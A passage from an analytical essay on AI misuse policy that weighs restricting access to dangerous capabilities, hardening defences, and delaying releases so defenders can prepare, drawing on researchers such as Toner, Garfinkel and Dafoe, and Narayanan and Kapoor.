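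Better algorithms reduce what security can protect, because once someone publishes an equally capable model, guarding the original no longer keeps that capability scarce. If other companies continue to catch up in about four months, even flawless security protects a capability for only about that long. The protection would last longer if those companies also withheld their models, which is one way release rules and security depend on each other.

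### When limits on a capability are warranted

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to decide whether a restriction is worth its cost. Almost every measure against misuse also obstructs legitimate use, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuses with the total benefit from uses. The targetedness ratio compares how strongly the measure affects each. In simplified form,

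(harm from misuse ÷ benefit from use) × (share of misuse prevented ÷ share of use lost).

A result above one means the harm a measure prevents outweighs the benefit it sacrifices, before counting what it costs to run. Suppose 100,000 people want an AI system's help with virology for good purposes and ten want it for an attack. An identity check that turns away 90% of the attackers and 1% of the others has a targetedness ratio of 90. If the average misuse does 10,000 times as much harm as the average good use does good, the value ratio is one and the result is 90. If the average misuse does only ten times as much harm, the result is 0.09, and the check sacrifices more benefit than the harm it prevents.

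Limits can be poorly targeted in practice. Anderljung and Hazell mention an early OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text, which caught 26% of such text but also flagged 9% of human writing. A virology check with that accuracy would lower the first result from 90 to about three. Limits on capabilities are often imprecise because they act long before any harm. A company asked how best to break into a computer network may not know whether the person asking is a criminal or works for the network's owner.

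For this reason Anderljung and Hazell usually prefer measures that act later, such as blocking harmful material or punishing offenders. They think limits on capabilities are more likely to be warranted when later measures are not effective enough, the harm from misuse is large, and there is a targeted way to intervene. The first condition makes the case for restriction depend partly on how well targets can be hardened. That case is stronger for nuclear weapons, which are very hard to defend against, than for an attack that a software patch would stop. As defences improve, a limit that was once justified can become unnecessary.

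One of their examples meets the first two conditions but shows how difficult the third can be to meet. In 2021, two researchers changed a system for designing medicines so that it favoured toxicity instead of penalising it, and within hours they had a list of over 40,000 possible toxins. They used public software and data and a 2015 laptop, so no chip control could have stopped them. Anderljung and Hazell still favour keeping the best drug-design models on their owners' servers, because it is better for fewer people to have this capability, even if some can build their own models. But they expect controls on making the chemicals to matter more, since a predicted toxin is harmless until somebody produces it.

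### Enforcement as costs fall

The main objection to restriction, which Toner's uranium example illustrates, is that the same amount of control requires more and more intrusion as costs fall. Suppose a government used the 750-chip limit to stop people from training models with a certain dangerous capability. It would have to lower the limit to 75 chips after a tenfold gain in efficiency, and to eight, the number in a single standard server, after a hundredfold gain. If efficiency rose sixfold per year, the limit would reach eight chips in about two and a half years. Inspectors who started with a few large data centres would then have to watch university departments and small companies, nearly all of them harmless.

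In Bostrom's example of a nuclear weapon that is easy to make, secrecy and a ban on the materials both fail. Deterrence fails too, because some people don't mind getting caught. That leaves preventive policing, the ability to stop anyone who starts preparing such an act. He imagines a version in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers investigate suspicious behaviour. It would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Every state would have to take part, because one safe haven could be enough for a disaster.

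Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk of civilisational devastation by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how deadly a technology that made such destruction easy would be. An average person might be able to use it to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of nearly four factors of ten, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the deadliness lies within one particular factor of two, and the chance of that is about log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3.9, or 8%. The same arithmetic applies to a control that halves the number of holders. The estimate covers only technologies that are easy to use and extremely destructive, and Bostrom does not claim that AI is one of them.

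Bostrom does not recommend building such a system either. He argues that the possibility of dangerous inventions is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, a reason others must weigh against the dangers of those powers. His extreme case shows what full control of a cheap capability available to everyone would require. Most people would reject this unless the danger were both enormous and obvious, and by then there might be too little time to build the system.

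Supporters of restriction can reply that it only needs to work for a while. Bostrom notes that a new technology may at first require specialised equipment and training. For some years, closer screening of the people who work in certain laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk and give others time to prepare more lasting protection. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect oversight of the largest users of computing power to help "at least for a time". This oversight need not become more intrusive if the government is willing to drop it once the capability becomes cheap. The reply is sound if another protection is ready by then. Otherwise the restriction has only postponed the danger. The section on delaying access covers what defenders could do with the time.

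Governments could also restrict only the most dangerous capabilities. A ban on publishing expert-level virology models would leave nearly all users of AI unaffected, so even a small reduction in risk could justify it. But a narrow ban would not last longer than a broad one, because the computation needed for a dangerous skill may fall just as fast as for a harmless one. To make the ban permanent, a government would still eventually have to inspect individual servers.

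### Costs to users, power and defence

Restriction takes useful tools away from people who would never misuse them, and some of the loss falls on others too. Anderljung and Hazell warn that if academics cannot study the leading models, society will understand the models' limits and effects less well. They also note that restriction can have benefits, since email would be much less useful without spam filtering. A restriction that prevented an epidemic would benefit even people who had never used AI.

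Limits on who may hold a technology also give power to the remaining holders and to whoever chooses them, and do nothing to reduce the danger from those holders. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips going to US-headquartered companies that meet its conditions. A Brazilian company may therefore have to wait for permission from Washington while an American competitor in the same city does not. Bostrom warns that, at the extreme, global surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

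Restriction may also shut out defenders, because an AI that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the companies that would repair them. Suppose that without restriction, defences would cut the success probability, s, by two thirds each year. A restriction halves the number of actors, N, for two years but also slows the defenders, so that s falls by only half each year. After two years, s is a quarter of its starting value instead of a ninth, and the hazard is 12.5% higher than it would have been without the restriction, even with half as many actors. When the restriction ends and N returns to its old path, the hazard is 2.25 times what it would have been. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a government should consider who would use the AI to build defences before it decides whom to exclude. Licensing large software companies and public laboratories would avoid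 part of the loss. It would do less for the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, who may lack both an institution to vouch for them and the time to apply.

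## Lowering the chance that an attack succeeds

A defence that lowers the success probability, s, works against everyone who attempts the attack, including people who already have the capability. It also works against states and licensed companies, which would normally still have the capability under a restriction, although well-funded teams are harder to stop.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues sort measures outside the AI system into three groups. Avoidance measures make a harmful use less likely, by making it harder or by threatening to punish it. Defence measures reduce the initial harm if someone attempts the use anyway. Remedy measures limit the damage that follows the initial harm.

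Their main example is spear phishing, sending messages tailored to particular people to trick them into giving an attacker access. In it, a criminal uses AI to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. He hopes to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign state, which could copy the weapons or learn their weaknesses.

To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government can make prosecution more likely. To defend against it, the company can train staff to recognise suspicious messages and install software that flags them. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to a few people and require a colleague's approval to open them. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so a buyer doesn't know which to trust. Stolen designs are often hard to use without people who know how to apply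 them, so the government can also make it less attractive for the company's engineers to work for the foreign state. All these measures work equally well whichever AI model wrote the messages.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. Society identifies and assesses a risk, finds and compares possible responses, then implements the best ones and measures whether they work. They call the capacity to keep repeating this cycle "resilience." Early information helps with the first step. For example, two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. The third step can be very slow. With smoking, decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and action to reduce it. Delays occur because people don't know what to do, institutions lack money or skill, or countries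 fail to coordinate.

The length of the cycle limits how fast s can fall. If each cycle takes T years and divides s by g, the rate of decline is d = (ln g)/T. If N, the number of capable actors, doubles every year, a cycle that halves s must take less than a year for the hazard to fall, and a three-year cycle must cut s by more than 87.5%.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, gives road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, while speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving also helped. This shows that protection can outpace a growing source of danger. The comparison is limited, though, because the number of cars did not double every few months and nobody was deliberately trying to defeat the safety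 measures.

### Layers and shared weaknesses

Several imperfect barriers can give strong protection if they fail independently. If an attacker must pass three barriers and each stops 90% of attempts, the share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If a shared weakness disables all three barriers in 5% of attempts, that share rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%.

| Barriers, each stopping 90% | Attempts in which a shared weakness disables them all | Attempts that get through |
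|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0.1% |
| 4 | none | 0.01% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 5% | 5.01% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.1% |

If three barriers share a weakness, adding a fourth stops almost no additional attacks unless the fourth lacks that weakness. Reducing the shared weakness from 5% to 1% cuts successful attacks by nearly four fifths.

The arms manufacturer might rely on a spam filter, alert employees and a rule that a manager must approve access to sensitive files. An attacker who takes over a manager's email account could defeat all three, because the filter lets internal mail through, employees recognise the sender, and the attacker can send the approval himself. Requiring managers to approve access in person would make that barrier independent of the email system. A company that buys three security products built on the same AI model may have a similar weakness, since one trick could get past all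 three.

The 5% is also unlikely to stay constant. Attackers look for shared weaknesses, and once somebody publishes one, others can use it. If half of all attempts exploited a weakness that every barrier shared, about half would succeed, no matter how many barriers there were.

### The balance of offence and defence

AI can make both attack and defence cheaper. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that doubling both sides' budgets may help one side more than the other, because how much an attacker must outspend a defender can change with the amount each side spends. Military writers often describe this balance as a fixed ratio, such as $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defences.

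One of their models concerns unknown software flaws. A system has V flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defenders find and repair D. The two searches are independent, so the defenders will on average have repaired a share D/V of the attacker's finds. The expected number of flaws the attacker can use is therefore

A × (V − D)/V,

as long as neither side has found more than V. If there are 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the results are as follows.

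| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 18.75 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put in more effort, the attacker benefits at first, because two small random searches rarely find the same flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort by both favours the defenders, who leave fewer for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Defenders still have reason to keep making repairs in the early phase, because each one reduces the number of usable flaws for any given effort by the attacker.

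Repairing only half of a target's flaws still leaves it easy to attack. If defenders repair 50 of 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one that works. If they repair 90, the attacker needs to find ten, and if they repair 99, all 100.

The same assumptions can be extended to many attackers, a case Garfinkel and Dafoe do not work out. Suppose the defenders have repaired 50 of 100 flaws and each attacker independently finds ten of the 100. One attacker then has about five usable flaws, ten attackers together have about 33, and 100 attackers have practically all 50 that the defenders missed. Halving the number of attackers from 100 barely changes how many flaws they can use, whereas repairing half the remaining flaws halves that number.

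These results depend on the number of flaws being limited. If programmers create new ones faster than defenders find them, the stage that favours defence never arrives. Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen if they use similar tools. They consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but expect such searching to favour defence decisively if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

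They find a similar pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border gives little protection, since an invader can go round it, while a wall along the whole border may be very effective. The pattern will appear if a fully defended point is secure, defenders can eventually cover every point, an attacker can exploit the gaps until then, and the attack as a whole fails if, and only if, it fails at every point. It can also appear when not all of these conditions hold.

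Missile defence probably does not meet the condition of full coverage. Defenders could not easily fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Suppose ten missiles face 20 interceptors, two for each missile, and every interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target. On average, 10 × 0.5², or 2.5 missiles, get through. If both sides use ten times as many, 25 get through, because every interceptor can still miss. This is a serious problem for a target that a single missile can destroy.

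Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to future work, so their models don't establish that hardening will keep pace in general. The models suggest that it can where defenders can cover nearly all the ways an attack could succeed.

### Defending with stronger models

Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders may have an advantage that the equal-effort calculation leaves out. By the time a dangerous capability reaches ordinary users, the leading companies usually have better models, which they could use to find software flaws before attackers do. These companies also have more computing power, so they can run more copies of a model, or run them faster, even when attackers have an equally good one.

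A performance ceiling can remove the advantage of having a better system. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better system now adds very little. If performance at finding flaws in a given program reached a similar ceiling, attackers would eventually match defenders. This would not help attackers in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, because defenders who have found and repaired every flaw leave nothing to exploit. But in a field where attacks are inherently easier than defences, reaching the ceiling would leave defenders worse off.

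Pilz and colleagues expect that in some fields, having a better model than the attacker will not guarantee a successful defense, and they are particularly worried about biotechnology. A model that is excellent at predicting how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model, because designing the agent and curing its victims are different tasks.

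The lead is also smaller against attackers with large budgets. Pilz and colleagues point out that an authoritarian state or an irresponsible company can train models much closer to the frontier than an individual can. Stronger models may therefore protect better against individuals and small groups than against states.

A good defensive model protects people only after someone puts its results to use. Pilz and colleagues note that a cybersecurity system may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human, which creates risks of its own. A system that protects people from AI-written manipulation might have to read their private messages. Companies may not build such defences unless a government pays for them, and even willing buyers need time to adopt them. If open-weight models catch up with the leading models in four months and a hospital takes a year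 to approve and install a defence, the hospital is exposed for eight months after the capability becomes widely available.

### Sotos's doubts about defence

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that a technology that could end civilisation would necessarily prompt an effective defence before long, though he calls them speculative.

Sotos first points to the number of possible attacks, each of which may need a different defence. The influenza A virus has a genome of about 14,000 letters. Changing two of them gives some 880 million variants, and changing three gives about 12 trillion. But he acknowledges that only a small fraction of these would behave differently or escape existing immunity. People would therefore need far fewer defences than there are variants. A protective mask, for example, can work against strains that differ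 in thousands of ways.

Broad defences would also reduce his estimate that people could be exposed for a million years if there were a million attacks and each took a year of work to defend against. If each defence covered 1,000 attacks and ten teams worked at once, the work would take 100 years, which is still a long time to remain vulnerable.

He also stresses that a defence has to reach the people it is meant for. Unless people can be vaccinated beforehand, responders must detect the attack, identify the agent, develop a remedy, test it, manufacture perhaps billions of doses, distribute them and administer them, all before the disease takes hold. If each of these seven steps had a 90% chance of finishing in time, independently of the others, the whole response would succeed only 48% of the time. This is a strong objection to relying on a response that begins after an attack, but it matters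 much less for protection already in place.

Even a defence that is ready may depend on leaders activating it promptly. Sotos adds that an attacker could target the decision-making. Giving everyone a remedy to use when they see fit would avoid that problem, but he doubts that any government would trust its people that much. Some defences don't need anyone to activate them in an attack. Spam filters check every message, and backup generators can start automatically when the power fails. Where someone does have to decide, governments can agree in advance on the conditions for acting, but if those conditions are too easily met, false alarms will cause disruption.

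Sotos also suggests that some defences may be impossible in principle. He mentions a theorem, which Cooper had applied to biology, that no program can stop every possible piece of self-replicating software. Sotos is unsure whether it strictly applies to living things. Even if it does, it would not rule out a defence that stops 99.9% of attacks. Such a defence would greatly reduce repeatable harms like blackouts. It would be much less reassuring against attacks that could end civilisation, because 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success.

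His remaining concern is that an attack could bring civilisation down without directly killing many people, by disrupting the infrastructure or industries that a crowded world relies on and causing enough social chaos. Defenders therefore have more to protect, but they also have more chances to stop the disruption from leading to collapse, for instance by repairing the power grid before food and water run short.

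Sotos's paper also offers a way to judge whether a defence will arrive in time, by comparing its development time with the time until the risk of catastrophe reaches 1%. If 10,000 people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the risk reaches 1% after ten years. If their number doubles every year, it reaches 1% after three. A defence that takes five years to develop would be ready in time in the first case but not the second.

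### Attackers who choose softer targets

Defending some targets may simply send attackers to others. Suppose criminals attack a country's hospitals 100 times a year, succeeding 20% of the time against unprotected hospitals and 2% of the time against protected ones.

| Hospitals protected | Successes if attackers choose at random | Successes if attackers choose unprotected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
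| None | 20 | 20 |
| Half | 11 | 20 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 20 |
| All | 2 | 2 |

If attackers can tell which hospitals are protected and don't care which one they hit, defences don't make the country as a whole any safer until nearly every hospital has them. This is an extreme version of the gap exploitation in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models. The problem is made worse because rich hospitals can usually install defences first, which shifts attacks to poorer ones.

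Real attackers are probably less flexible. Some want to damage a particular organisation, and others know one kind of system and would need time to learn another. Defenders can also hide which targets they have protected, which makes attackers' choices more random. Displacement can even be an improvement if the softer target matters less, because an attack on a clothing shop does less harm than a national blackout.

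Displacement therefore matters most when many targets could lead to the same catastrophe. Protecting one city's airport would do little against a contagious disease that an attacker could release in any other city. The models don't establish how often attackers switch targets in practice, which is an empirical question. A government that assumes attackers never switch will overestimate what partial protection achieves.

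### Who pays for shared defences

A company has a reason to buy a defence when it would bear the loss from an attack itself. Suppose an electricity company could spend $10 million on a defence that prevents an expected $50 million of damage, but $45 million of that damage would fall on its customers. The defence would benefit society as a whole, but the company would lose $5 million by buying it. The government could change the company's decision by requiring the defence, subsidising it, or making the company liable for its customers' losses.

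Displacement can distort spending in the opposite direction. A bank gains if a visible security system sends criminals to another bank, even if total crime stays the same. Left to themselves, organisations may therefore spend too much on protection that moves attackers elsewhere and too little on protection that everyone shares.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives companies and governments a more self-interested reason to pay. It compares the use of AI to a marathon in which accidents and misuse reduce the benefits every year. A country that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could eventually overtake an early adopter. Suppose the early adopter gains 100 units of benefit a year and loses 40 to AI incidents, while a second country starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 20. The second country catches up in total net benefit eight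 years after the first one started.

This is a good argument for preventing the frequent, moderate incidents that Jackson mainly discusses, because the organisation that prevents them keeps much of the benefit. It is weaker for rare catastrophes. Competitors who paid nothing may benefit just as much from a defence against an epidemic, and a company can't lose more than it owns, however many people its failure harms. Governments and charities therefore have to pay for much of the protection against the largest risks.

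Some funders already direct money to organisations that cannot protect themselves. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* notes that many large companies can spend heavily on their own cybersecurity, and says the foundation plans to concentrate on important organisations with fewer resources. If attackers look for the weakest target, extra protection for these organisations is likely to do the most good.

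### Resilience programmes in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation also plans to make the materials and equipment for biological weapons harder to obtain, to detect outbreaks earlier, and to improve technologies such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), its initial grants in June 2026 totaled more than $130 million. Not all of this money goes toward lowering the chance that an attack succeeds, because the total includes grants for AI model safety and for work on how AI affects young people.

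The British government announced a larger package in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* adds that £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats, and that the AI Security Institute will receive another £120 million.

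UA.News' *UK government announces £600 million to protect against AI threats*, which summarises a Channel NewsAsia report, puts the whole package at around £600 million, including £130 million to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and the wider economy. OpenAI and Anthropic will also offer the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for their models. This would give defenders more access to strong models, as Pilz and colleagues recommend.

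Biosecurity and cybersecurity together receive £295 million, about half the package. The AI Security Institute tests models, and its results can inform restrictions as well as defences. Much of the rest supports British industry, research and training, including a chip design academy and companies that use AI in robotics. The headline total is therefore a poor measure of how much Britain is spending to make attacks fail.

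Information about results is harder to find than information about budgets. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilot projects helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The effect on s depends on how many vulnerabilities remain. If the systems started with 1,100, the pilots removed about nine tenths of them, but if they started with 100,000, the pilots removed only about 1%, which would make little difference to an attacker.

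## Delaying access in order to prepare defences

A restriction that will fail within a few years can still prevent a catastrophe if defenders use those years to lower the success probability, s, before the number of capable actors, N, grows. The benefit depends on which defences they finish before the restriction fails.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner sets out an argument that is common among people who work on AI safety:

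1. AI is getting better at programming, scientific research and other skilled work.
2. At some point this could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
3. Enough people want to do such things that some of them will try.
4. Nobody can reliably stop them at present, and one success could kill thousands or millions of people.
5. The only way to manage the risk is therefore to keep dangerous models from spreading.

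She accepts the first four steps but rejects the fifth, for the reason her uranium example illustrates. She also thinks many supporters of open-source AI stop too early when they conclude that governments should do nothing. If the first four steps are right, the danger remains whether or not restriction works.

Toner proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability is first clearly seen and when it becomes widely available. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help infrastructure companies rework their security, build the best models' skills into widely used security software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against biological threats, they could screen DNA orders, develop vaccines and antivirals that work on many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease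 monitoring. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples. Many of these measures don't require AI, so they could work even where an attacker's model is as good as the defender's.

There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions delay its end, for example when companies keep their newest models private and comparable open models appear only months later. Better forecasting moves its start earlier. Some AI companies run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded in 2025 that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Unlike restrictions, forecasting takes nothing away from users, but a wrong forecast could lead a government to pay for the wrong defences.

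She concedes that very fast progress could defeat the strategy. If several new dangers arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, she would not expect it to go well. Even a single danger might leave too little time, or the necessary defences might be too hard to put in place. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She claims only that preparing defences during the buffer is a better use of effort than trying to prevent access indefinitely.

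### How much a delay can achieve

If hardening halves s every year, the share of s left after t months is 2^(−t/12). A 4-month delay then leaves 79% of s, and a 24-month delay leaves 25%. If nobody hardens anything, s doesn't change during the delay.

| Time hardening takes to halve s | s left after 4 months | s left after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 79% | 25% |
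| 5 years | 95% | 76% |
| No hardening | 100% | 100% |

For a four-month delay to halve s, hardening would have to reduce s eightfold a year. That rate may be realistic if a few companies can fix the main weaknesses with a software update, but it is very unlikely if thousands of hospitals have to replace old equipment.

These figures assume that work begins on the first day. If hospitals need six months to get money and hire staff, a 24-month delay leaves 35% of s instead of 25%, and a four-month delay ends before they have started. The four-month delay still shortens their exposure by four months.

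The number of people who would use the capability can also grow unnoticed during a delay. Suppose this number, N, doubles every year while a restriction keeps them all from getting access, and s halves every year. When the restriction ends after two years, N is four times as large as at the start and s is a quarter as large, so the hazard is the same as if everyone had got access on the first day. The restriction prevented two years of risk, but better defences only offset the growth in N.

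### The case for putting resilience first

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) go further than Toner in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to spread through society much as electricity and the internet did. They want policymakers to reject nonproliferation and concentrate on resilience, which they define broadly to include making harm less likely as well as less severe.

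One of their reasons is that restriction is brittle. It may stop working as soon as someone leaks a model's weights or an adversary learns to train a similar one. Relying on it also draws attention away from defences at the points where attacks happen. And if restrictions leave only a few companies in the market, many products will depend on the same model, so one flaw could expose them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

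They don't expect safeguards inside models to solve the problem either, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. A filter on the recipient's email system is more likely to detect the fraud.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of catastrophe. There are no comparable past events to count and no precise models of the process, so the estimates vary enormously. The objection is fair for most of the numbers anyone could put into N × a × s, but it does not affect the comparison in the table above, which gives the share of s that remains, whatever its starting value.

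In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked what would follow if Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI were wrong. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson 2026) praises their essay but gives weight to the possibility that AI will soon improve itself and develop dangerous abilities very quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 reply, also published by the Knight Institute, quotes him as saying he could understand "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

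The reply names three features that make a government measure extraordinary: acting on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdening people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan think the justification for restricting AI is weak because open-weight models and public access to the leading companies' models limit the time gained to a few months. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict those as well, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They therefore ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

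They also give two examples from computing. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, but courts and officials later undid most of those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download them, and they became standard for defenders. Both examples show that restricting a technology can mean losing the protection it offers. But neither closely matches biology, because encryption is mainly defensive and software companies can repair a flaw far faster than scientists can develop a vaccine.

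The brittleness objection is much stronger against a permanent restriction than a brief one. Suppose a restriction has a 20% chance each year of failing through a leak, a theft or a rival's release. The restriction has a 93% chance of lasting four months, but only an 11% chance of lasting ten years. A government that needs four months to finish a repair will probably have enough time, while one that relies on the restriction for ten years without strengthening its defences will probably be unprepared when it fails.

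Events in June 2026 give some support to the worry about escalation. Early that month, the White House set up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later, the administration had banned worldwide access to Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that the immediate cause was a way round the safeguards in Fable, a related Anthropic model. But the administration lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month, which shows that sudden restrictions can be temporary.

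### Why a few months can matter

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many separate organisations to act, and they think the US government is bad at all of this. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking, but the problem they describe also strengthens the case for delaying access. If schools and power companies will take years to improve their security, something else has to reduce the risk in the meantime.

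Money is a large part of the problem. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, asks Congress to fund the work of open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a major AI law was unlikely in 2026 and urged the administration to start preparing without one.

The same delay can be long enough to prepare for one danger and too short to help with another. The companies that control important software could use a private version of Mythos to find and repair flaws, and a few weeks may have been enough. Vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take far longer, so governments have to start on them before a model with the dangerous capability exists. Important software may therefore belong near the top row of the table, and much of biology near the bottom.

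Defenders may no longer have even a few months to prepare for some capabilities. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. The warning was general, but Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets it to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If he is right, delaying access to those abilities would now do little to help defenders, though delay could still help them prepare for the next ones.

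The two sides agree on several points. Toner supports keeping new models private for a time, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting advanced systems might help in the short run. They also say that government review of models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time. All three doubt that anyone can keep a given level of capability scarce for long, and all three want much more spending on defence. Toner adds that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when she presses them, that they want a delay of only a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. The others disagree mainly about whether a temporary restriction will stay temporary and whether it will distract governments from preparing.

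### *The Oracle's Gambit*

Two formal models from July 2026 address when a delay helps defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI company choosing how to release a new model. It can give the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers, or withhold it from both. The company chooses first, knowing that an attacker and a defender will each respond with their best moves.

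The attacker and defender race over one to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually over nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new software. Each side tries one step a week, and the quality of its AI determines the chance that the step succeeds. Once the attacker has an exploit, each week spent attacking does damage in proportion to the share of users without the patch.

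Nobody has measured these weekly chances. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who estimated them for five AI models from benchmark results. For a single flaw, the average time a side needs is the sum of 1/κ over its steps, where κ is the weekly chance of success. The published estimates imply these averages:

| AI available | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
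|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent, but the defender's losses fall slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2 units (one unit is the damage from a week's attack on an unpatched flaw). If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still uses Opus 4.6, losses fall to 9.5. Withholding the new model from everyone doesn't give the defender this lead, because both sides stay at the old level.

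Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete, but the table suggests this is only part of the explanation. With GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch slightly before the attacker has an exploit, despite the extra steps. With Mythos Preview, the attacker finishes first, because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold while the chance of writing a patch rose about three and a half times. A future model that improved patching more than attacking could therefore help defenders even if everyone got it at once.

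The company in the model weighs the defender's losses against what it loses itself by waiting. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, its best choice is to give defenders the new model 24 weeks early if there are two flaws and 12 weeks early if there is one. To allow for error in the estimates, Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation 150 times for each of four successive releases, varying the chances of success. Giving defenders some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the runs.

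This result supports giving defenders a head start more than it supports any particular length. The company's cost of waiting is an assumed value, chosen from a range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. The model covers only a few flaws, treats all defenders as one, and lets the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got. It also assumes that the attacker can't get a comparable model elsewhere. If an open-weight model caught up in four months, the last six or seven weeks of a 24-week head start would give the defender no advantage.

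### Who withholding delays

Commey's model includes this possibility. It divides the people affected into sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or find another route, opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is public, and a large, scattered population of defenders. If a company withholds its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year still lacks one after t years with probability e^(−λt). Releasing the model immediately therefore adds, on average,

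q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at that date, where q is how useful the model is to it.

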